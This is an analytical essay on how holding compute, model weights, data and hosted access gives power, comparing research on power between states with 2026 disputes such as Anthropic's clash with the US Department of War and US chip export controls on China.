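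Most people who "have" a leading model have only hosted access. They can send the model questions and build products on the answers, but they can't inspect it, copy it or keep it if the provider closes their account. When compute is short, one customer's use interferes with another's, because each answer occupies a chip for a moment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A provider that can't meet demand has to raise prices or choose which customers to turn away.

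A model's developer isn't always its host. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them, so Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, can cut off those customers at short notice. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these sales. Epoch AI points out that a developer may have no operational control over compute of this kind, and so may be unable to switch it to research.

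### Models that only their developer can use

People who work at an AI company may have access to a model that nobody outside the company can rent. This access could be the most exclusive holding of all, since outsiders can't study the model, prepare for it or, in some cases, know that it exists.

Anthropic made this kind of holding more important in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps and called them a voluntary start on rules he wants lawmakers to adopt (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One was to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Another was to move the start of training for its next model from November to January.

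News reports tended to conflate the delay with a pause on release, but the two affect who holds what in different ways. The delay gives competitors at least six weeks to catch up. A pause on release doesn't slow Anthropic's research. If the company finishes a better model during the pause, its staff can use it while customers still have the old one, which widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Withholding the model may still be the right decision if it would help people attack computer systems, but while this makes misuse by outsiders less likely, it also gives the company sole access for longer.

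Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Nolan reports that the wait is meant to address the worry that AI could build ever more capable successors. It applies only to building successors, so it wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model for something else, like trading or planning a lobbying campaign.

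### How far behind the open models are

A closed model is less exclusive the sooner people can download one that is just as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay in days by taking an open model's score on an index of model performance and looking up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it.

On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure for it depends a good deal on the date.

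How far open-weight models lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model towards public questions, intentionally or not, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would notice.

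*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate of the Chinese lag is longer than Raschka's 93 days for a Chinese model, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Raschka counts from the day the public could use the closed model, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before selling it, a Chinese model that matches it three months after release is six months behind.

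Chinese companies together own little more than 5% of the world's compute, yet one of them published a model that is only about three months behind the best. Rented and smuggled chips may account for some of this. Catching up with a capability also seems to take fewer resources than reaching it first. If so, a very large share of the world's chips gives its holder a lead of months, not years. That lead might be very useful to someone who needs to act before anybody else has the same model, but it is of little use to a firm that hopes to dictate terms to its customers indefinitely.

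### Data

Anyone can copy data, like weights, and many developers can train on the same data at once. The holder's advantage therefore depends on excluding others through secrecy, contract or law. Developers who release their weights are rarely as open with their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Exceptions outside those sixteen include a Swiss national model that a public consortium released with its weights, data and code.

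Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that holds data but hardly any of the other resources. The broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Google's millions of chips cannot replace recordings of people speaking the language. But the communities would lose some control if somebody leaked the recordings, and they would find it hard to remove the recordings from a model that a developer had already trained on them.

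A company with many users has a steady supply of data that nobody else gets. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could train their models directly on user feedback and so build a lead that open models would struggle to match. Developers of open models don't automatically learn anything from people who download the weights and run them on their own machines. Customers of a hosted model would then both pay the provider and help improve the model.

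There seems to be no public estimate of who holds how much data that would compare with Epoch AI's count of chips. One would be difficult to make because datasets of the same size can differ in scarcity. Ten thousand hours each of te reo Māori and English speech take up about the same disk space, but English speech is easy to find elsewhere.

### What the customer would do instead

As in the example of the two languages, each of these resources gives its holder leverage over people to the extent that they would be worse off without it. That depends on what they could use instead.

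Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year using a hosted model. With a rival provider's model it would earn $9.5 million a year, after a one-time switching cost of $0.5 million. If the first provider cut the firm off, the firm would lose $1 million in the first year, so it would make concessions worth up to about that much to keep its access. If there were no rival model and the firm would earn only $4 million a year without AI, losing access could cost it $6 million, although the provider has the same chips, weights and staff in both cases. Even $6 million may overstate the provider's leverage, because the provider would lose the firm's fees if it carried out the threat.

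This is why the gap between open and closed models matters for power. If last September's best model could do a firm's work well, the firm can download Kimi and need not worry much about its provider's decisions. Open models are six or seven months behind at finding weaknesses in computer systems, so a firm that does that work has more to lose. Closed models can also substitute for one another. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of them, and if their products are much alike, each provider's customers can switch to the other three.

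*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios for the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. In "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like off-patent medicines. In "Brent Crude AI", they are interchangeable but so expensive that only a few very large companies can produce them. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are affordable to build but hard to replace, because each depends on data from a particular field. In "Big AI", every generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and the few companies that can keep up sell models nobody else has.

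Model developers would have much leverage in Big AI and very little in Generic AI. Gahntz thinks that only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the leading AI laboratories. In Brent Crude AI, one developer could do little harm by refusing a customer, since others sell the same thing, but a handful of producers could do more harm by refusing together. Specialized Frontiers would favour whoever holds the data, which might be a hospital group or an engineering firm with few chips of its own.

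The present market seems to fall between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in a quarter, which shows how much it costs to stay in front, but the short lags behind the leading models suggest that most customers can find a fair substitute for most purposes. This reading could change if the big laboratories' private lead turned out to be much longer than their public one.

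Gahntz expects the companies that provide compute and chips to win in all four scenarios. He means that they will capture economic value, which is different from getting their way against resistance, but the reason matters for power too. A customer can switch models only if somebody has spare chips to run the new one. When compute is scarce, a firm that can't rent machines can't use a downloaded copy of Kimi, and chip owners can choose among buyers even if their chips are perfectly interchangeable.

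Developers have tried to protect themselves by buying compute from several suppliers. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google until it added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026, so no single supplier could now stop all of its work. Chip buyers can also switch from Nvidia's designs to Google's or Amazon's, but they would still depend on TSMC, which manufactures all three.

Nvidia also depends on its customers. Its four or five largest buyers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's account of its methods. The biggest buyers include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. If Nvidia refused to supply one of these buyers, it would lose a large part of its income and give that company a strong reason to replace Nvidia's chips permanently.

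## How well do resources predict who gets their way between states?

Nobody seems to have counted how often the company with more AI chips wins its disputes. Political scientists have made a similar count for states, because historians have recorded their populations, the size of their armies and the outcomes of their wars. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers 196 very unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. The side with far more people and soldiers won 139 of them, or 71%. Resources therefore predict the winner fairly well over the whole period, but the larger side won fewer than half of the wars that began in 1950 or later.

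### A bridge hand at a poker table

When the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, it had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. It withdrew in 1973 without getting what it wanted. Strong states often fail like this, a problem that Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) named "the paradox of unrealized power". The paper compared two explanations for it.

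When a state with great resources fails to get its way, one explanation is faulty conversion, meaning that it had the right resources but used them clumsily or lacked the will to use them. The other is that its resources suited a different purpose. As Baldwin puts it, the state had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Bombers with nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. The same weapons would hurt a country's chances of getting one of its citizens chosen as Secretary-General of the United Nations.

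Baldwin prefers the explanation about unsuitable resources, because analysts who blame conversion can call a strong state's leaders incompetent or timid whenever it loses, and keep their estimate of its strength. He accepts that skill and will matter, but he wants analysts to include the chance of successful conversion in their estimate before the event. They also need to consider the other side's values, since threatening to beat a masochist won't work, however strong the person threatening is. This approach fits Weber's definition of power as a chance of prevailing.

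Baldwin mainly criticized the habit of treating power like money. Someone who owns an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state can't exchange its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the developing countries. Savings prepare a household for both small and large emergencies, whereas a state that arms for the worst possible war may become worse at handling more likely disputes.

AI chips are easier to exchange for other resources than warheads are, because their owner can rent them out and spend the income on lawyers, land or electricity. But the owner can't be sure that this income will buy a court ruling or an export licence.

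One attempt to give each country a single score for power shows what Baldwin was worried about. In 1975, Ray Cline, who had been the CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence, proposed this formula:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Ray Cline's 1975 formula for national power adds together population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplies the total by the sum of strategic purpose and the will to pursue it. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35, partly because Cline gave Soviet strategy 0.8 and American strategy 0.3. Baldwin objected that the formula largely leaves out what a country is trying to get, and from whom. The Soviet Union collapsed sixteen years later, which makes it hard to say what the score measured, though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong about every dispute in 1975.

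In *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976), the political scientist Jeffrey Hart compared three measures of power: control over resources, control over other actors, and control over events and outcomes. He chose the third, mainly because only that approach allows for interdependence and collective action. Suppose ten oil exporters cut production together and the price doubles. None gives the others orders, and none has enough oil to move the price alone, so an analyst who looked only at each country's oil or its control over the others would miss what they achieved together.

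Measuring power by outcomes, as Hart does, is right for judging what happened but less helpful for forecasting, because outcomes are known only afterwards and partly reflect luck. An analyst who wants a forecast still has to start from resources and then check how often the side with more of them has won.

### The record of 196 wars

Arreguín-Toft's list allows such a check. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side was still ahead by at least five to one. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers meets that threshold, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10 and half of that is 5. In Vietnam the ratio was about 50 to one.

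His appendix gives the result of each war, and the totals for each half-century are as follows:

| War began | Wars | Stronger side won | Stronger side did not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 28 (88%) | 4 (13%) |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 63 (81%) | 15 (19%) |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 27 (64%) | 15 (36%) |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 21 (48%) | 23 (52%) |

The last column includes stalemates such as the Korean War, because Arreguín-Toft counted a war without a winner as a defeat for the stronger side. That is reasonable if the question is whether the strong get their way, but it somewhat overstates how often the weak won outright.

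Arreguín-Toft explains the upsets by strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to continue, for example through guerrilla warfare or the bombing of cities. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63%. Those wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others. Arreguín-Toft thinks delay helps the weak because people in a strong country expect a quick victory and turn against the war when it doesn't come.

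Only 22 wars were mixed, however, and if the weaker side had lost three more of them, it would have won just half. The classification of Vietnam, Arreguín-Toft's main example, is also uncertain. He counts it as a mixed war in his text but lists it in his appendix among those in which both sides used the same kind of strategy.

Strategy also explains little of the trend. Mixed wars rose from about 6% of the total before 1850 to 22% after 1950. At the success rates above, this would have reduced the stronger side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by 40. Arreguín-Toft mentions rival explanations, including the growth of nationalism after the Second World War and the spread of modern small arms to poorer countries. Whatever the cause, the same advantage in people and soldiers led to victory much less often in 1970 than in 1870, so applying either period's success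 rate to another century or kind of resource would be risky.

His account of Vietnam fits Baldwin's explanation quite well. The American army had prepared for a land war in Europe, and its training and equipment were hard to adapt to an enemy that avoided battle. Some of the American failure came from using resources badly, since commanders relied on artillery and air strikes that killed civilians and turned possible allies against them. But much of it came from having resources suited to a different kind of war.

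### Subtracting what a country needs for itself

Some of the winners listed as weak weren't obviously weak. Arreguín-Toft counts China as the stronger side in both the Second Opium War of 1856–60, which it lost to Britain and France, and the war it lost to Japan in 1895. China had far more people than any of these opponents, but most Chinese people were poor and used up nearly everything they produced.

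The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross totals, such as gross domestic product (GDP) or military spending, make poor and populous countries look stronger than they are. A country must first use its resources to feed, police and protect its own people, he argued, and can use only what remains in a contest with another country.

Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, while country B has 50 million who each produce $30,000. A looks stronger by GDP, with $2 trillion to B's $1.5 trillion. But if each person costs $1,500 a year to support and govern, A has $0.5 trillion left over and B has about $1.4 trillion.

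Nobody has reliable figures for these costs across two centuries, so Beckley used a rough substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. With GDP in trillions, A scores 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 and B scores 1.5 × 30,000 = 45,000. Like the subtraction, this puts B ahead, but it exaggerates the gap. B's score is eleven times A's, while its surplus is less than three times A's. The score is better for ranking countries than for judging how far apart they are.

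Beckley found that his measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures did. When he put it into recent studies that had used the standard indicators, it improved the statistical fit of most of them. But it is still a measure of resources and can't explain every upset. In Vietnam it would have done worse than GDP, because the United States led North Vietnam in both income per person and total output.

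Beckley's subtraction makes sense for chips too. A company that owns a million chips but has promised 900,000 of them to customers has fewer available for something new than a rival with 300,000 chips and no such promises. Meta, for example, has many of its chips tied up in running recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. The comparison with countries isn't exact, because a company can break a contract and pay damages, or let its recommendations get worse for a while, but a country can't stop feeding its people. An analyst would therefore want to know both how many chips a company has free today and how much it would cost to free more.

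### States that sit at a hub

A state can also get its way using something it doesn't own. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine the networks that carry money and information between countries. Businesses tend to route their dealings through a few intermediaries, or hubs, because sharing one is cheaper, and newcomers join the hubs that most others already use. Once a hub is established, leaving it is costly unless many others leave at the same time.

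Farrell and Newman describe two ways for a state to exploit a network hub. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch all the others. It can also keep adversaries out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies at home that let it give the hub's operators the necessary orders.

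Their two main cases differ on these conditions. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, runs a messaging service that banks around the world use to arrange transfers. Both the United States and the European Union have jurisdiction over it, according to the encyclopedia article *Weaponized interdependence*, and after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury compelled it to hand over financial data in secret. The United States and its allies can also cut others off from SWIFT if they agree among themselves.

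The United States has the jurisdiction and institutions to obtain information from the internet's main hubs without its allies' consent. But Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be excluded. It can therefore use both the panopticon and chokepoint effects in banking, but only the panopticon effect on the internet. The size of its economy or army can't explain the difference, because these are the same in both cases.

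Two case histories can show that the conditions matter, but not how often a state that controls a hub succeeds. Shutting others out of a hub also doesn't always get them to do what the state wants. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it reimposed sanctions that also applied to foreign companies, and its European allies protested. Many of these companies left Iran rather than lose access to American finance. Iran responded from 2019 by exceeding the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment. The same financial hub gave the United States a great deal of power over European companies but much less over Iran's nuclear programme.

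Newman told the Wilson Quarterly (2020) that hardly any countries outside the United States and Europe could reach the key chokepoints, and that China was trying to create the next hub with its 5G networks.

Farrell and Newman's conditions apply fairly directly to AI. A government with jurisdiction over a provider of hosted model access could monitor foreign customers or have them cut off, if its laws allowed. US controls on chip exports also rely on a chokepoint. The argument doesn't apply to model weights that people have already downloaded. Farrell and Newman make a similar exception for commodities that many suppliers sell without any shared network.

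### Disputes that never became wars

Weak states often give in to much stronger ones without a fight, and the 71% success rate leaves those cases out because it covers only wars. Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands. Its neighbours accept 80, and the other 20 lead to wars, of which the strong state wins 14. A historian of these wars would report a success rate of 70%, although the state got what it wanted 94 times out of 100.

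The error can also go the other way. If the same state wanted 50 other things but never asked because it expected to fail, it got only 94 of the 150 things it wanted, or 63%. Public disputes between AI companies and governments are a selected sample for the same reasons. A company that never goes to court may be getting everything it wants in private meetings, or it may have given up.

The wars also involved resources that usually change slowly. By contrast, a company with five times as many chips as its rival would lose its lead in about 16 months if it stopped buying and the rival's stock grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity. The average mixed war on Arreguín-Toft's list lasted more than three times as long. A count of chips at the start of a long dispute may therefore be of very little use for predicting who will have more at the end.

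Finally, the strong sides in these wars depended on soldiers who had to keep fighting and, in democracies, on voters who had to keep supporting them. Weak opponents often won by outlasting the patience of those soldiers and voters. An actor that needed fewer people to carry out its plans would be harder to outlast, so the record since 1950 may overstate the chances of resisting one. A company in a dispute with its own government is also in a worse position than most of the weak winners on the list. Many of them were rebels with weapons and places to hide, whereas the company relies on data centres that stay in one place and need a grid connection.

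## When have holders of AI resources failed or succeeded in getting their way?

Disputes over AI are too few and too recent to count the way Arreguín-Toft counted wars. But some are well documented, partly because they ended up in court. For each one, an analyst can ask what the two sides held, what they wanted, who resisted, and what happened.

### The right to dismiss a chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The directors could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors wanted the company to continue under someone else.

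Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's compute, but it had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

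The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's firing, and in March 2024 OpenAI published the firm's finding that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". The review also found that the directors hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company. They had the right to remove Altman, but to keep him out they also needed several hundred people to continue working for his replacement.

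Weber would have asked what tied these people to the board. Many were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go together, with enough compute to continue their work. Without it, each employee would have had to wonder how many others would really leave.

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 got some of what they wanted. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an investigation, and Adam D'Angelo, one of those directors, kept his seat. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The board had used much the same right without success in 2023, although a board that used it again would presumably talk to the staff and Microsoft first.

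### Anthropic's trust and its one special share

Anthropic has divided formal rights differently. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Amodei and the other co-founders would get stock with extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders.

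The public filing followed on October 26. According to Fortune's account that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their voting power lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

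Public shareholders have zero voting power on the matters that the special share covers, as Luxembourg once did. Even a fund that bought a fifth of the ordinary shares could never change a result, because the founders' 50.1% is a majority without it. Any contest that could change the result would take place inside the founders' holding company, among at most seven people.

The trust's position is harder to assess. If the directors it elects dismissed Amodei, they would have the formal right to do so, as OpenAI's directors did, but the trustees have no chips and no staff of their own to run the models. The remaining co-founders would still have their 50.1%, and many employees might side with them. But the employees would need another company willing to hire them in large numbers and supply the compute, and a rival could not count on getting the right to use Claude's weights, whereas Microsoft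 already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology in 2023.

The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. No serious dispute has tested these arrangements, so although the filing is good evidence of who may vote on what, it is weak evidence of who would win.

### A company against its government

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the present government's name for the Department of Defense, is the best documented of these cases. The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That July, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn, the Department asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but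 not these two.

Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had developed the model but had no control over the copies the Department used. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Department was running it. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. Its leverage came from being able to refuse the next contract and from training the next model.

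The Department could buy from other companies, and it had the legal powers of the state. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

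Anthropic refused on February 26. The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. This comes very close to what Weber called domination, since the order itself was the reason for acting. By contrast, when OpenAI's directors had given their staff an instruction, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

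But the president's chain of command did not include Anthropic. It still refused to sign, and on March 9 it sued in two courts.

### The argument over who decides

The Department objected to a supplier deciding how the military could use its AI, and its case didn't depend on wanting to do either of the forbidden things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on, commanders can't be sure what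 the system will do.

Two episodes made this worry more concrete. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Department he had no objection to that use.

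Anthropic made a technical argument that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. This is a good answer to Parnell, because a promise to act lawfully offers little protection where the law has gaps. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

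The Department's argument seems a strong reason to buy from another supplier, since an army can reasonably refuse a tool that comes with conditions. It is a much weaker reason to stop a firm that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin accepted that the Department was free to choose its supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond this choice.

### Two laws and two rulings

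Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with similar names for the danger but different definitions of it.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
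| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. One piece of evidence was a March 4 email in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" about a new contract. Two days earlier, he had written a memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

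The appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the other designation, upheld it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, considers this reading far too broad. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

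The two courts also examined Anthropic's power over different models. Lin considered models the Department was already running, over which Anthropic had no control. The appeals judges replied that the Department could not go on using models "trapped in amber" and would want new versions, whose behavior Anthropic shapes. Both points seem right. A developer that hands over a copy gives up control of that copy, but the buyer still depends on the developer for the next one. This dependence matters less if the buyer would notice an unwelcome change, and Lin found that the Department and outside companies test every new model before the Department uses it.

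Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law targeted deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The September ruling left Anthropic shut out of the Department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling allowed it to keep working with other agencies. After the first rulings in the spring, MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. This narrower restriction was already a retreat from Hegseth's original order. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that government lawyers had told the San Francisco court that contractors remained free to use Claude in other work.

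On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

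### What the Department and Anthropic each got

The Department wanted Claude without restrictions and, by its own account, failed to get it. It succeeded in removing Anthropic as a supplier, which it could have done in February by letting the contract talks fail. Other parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, Anthropic offered agencies a new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems. The National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

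Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer it had wanted to apply them to. More than a hundred business customers also asked it about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said the designation had damaged its reputation before the sale of shares.

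The largest effect may have been on other developers. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It may have wanted the business anyway, so the deal doesn't show that it was afraid. But every supplier now knows what could happen if it refuses. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about how AI may concentrate power. The warning applies to governments at least as much as to companies, because the government made the more severe threats, even though it had not built the model.

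### Denying China chips

In the third case, a government used a chokepoint against another government. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and over American software and machines that foreign chip factories need. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, in order to hold back China's progress in advanced AI, especially for military purposes. The Chinese government and Chinese companies resisted, and Nvidia lobbied for permission to keep selling.

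US chip controls have made chips harder for Chinese companies to get. These companies own only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. But the United States wanted the controls to make Chinese AI fall behind, and the evidence on whether they have done so is mixed.

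The two sides measure the gap differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests placed it close to American models released only two months earlier. Both figures appear in Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, which summarises an article by Emanuele Rossi. Even eight months is a modest gap for an industry with so few chips. It is also hard to know whether, without the controls, China would have been level, ahead, or the same few months behind.

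Chinese developers partly got round the controls by renting chips abroad. A data centre in another country could legally buy Nvidia's chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet, so the chips didn't enter China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

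Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, twice the present interval, if it loses this access entirely. The Business Times reported this forecast in November, before any such loss, from unnamed sources with an interest in the matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed model when Moonshot released it, and its lag grows until the next release. With releases six months apart, the lag would range from two to eight months and average five. With releases a year apart, it would range from two to fourteen months and average eight. By this rough calculation, the rule would add three months to the average lag, or more if the new models were also weaker when they came out.

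Whether a three-month lead matters depends on what the United States does with it. Rossi notes that governments must turn a technical lead into something their armed forces can use, which may take longer than the lead lasts. A navy that needs two years to approve a new system gains little from an eight-month lead in the laboratory. A company selling a product, or an agency looking for flaws in a rival's computers, could use the lead much sooner.

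China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, weapons and electronics. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made with them. Some carmakers, including Ford, soon ran short of magnets and had to stop production. China announced much wider controls that October. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the wider controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

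A country with few advanced chips got an American export rule suspended with the help of metals. It did not get the chip controls lifted, and the later rule on remote use shows that American officials still felt able to tighten them. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls again, according to The Washington Sun.

China also weakened the American position by turning chips down. In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it. They wanted Chinese factories to have customers and said they were worried about the chip's security. A threat to withhold something has much less force once the other side has decided to manage without it, even if doing so hurts it considerably.

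### Customers who lose their provider

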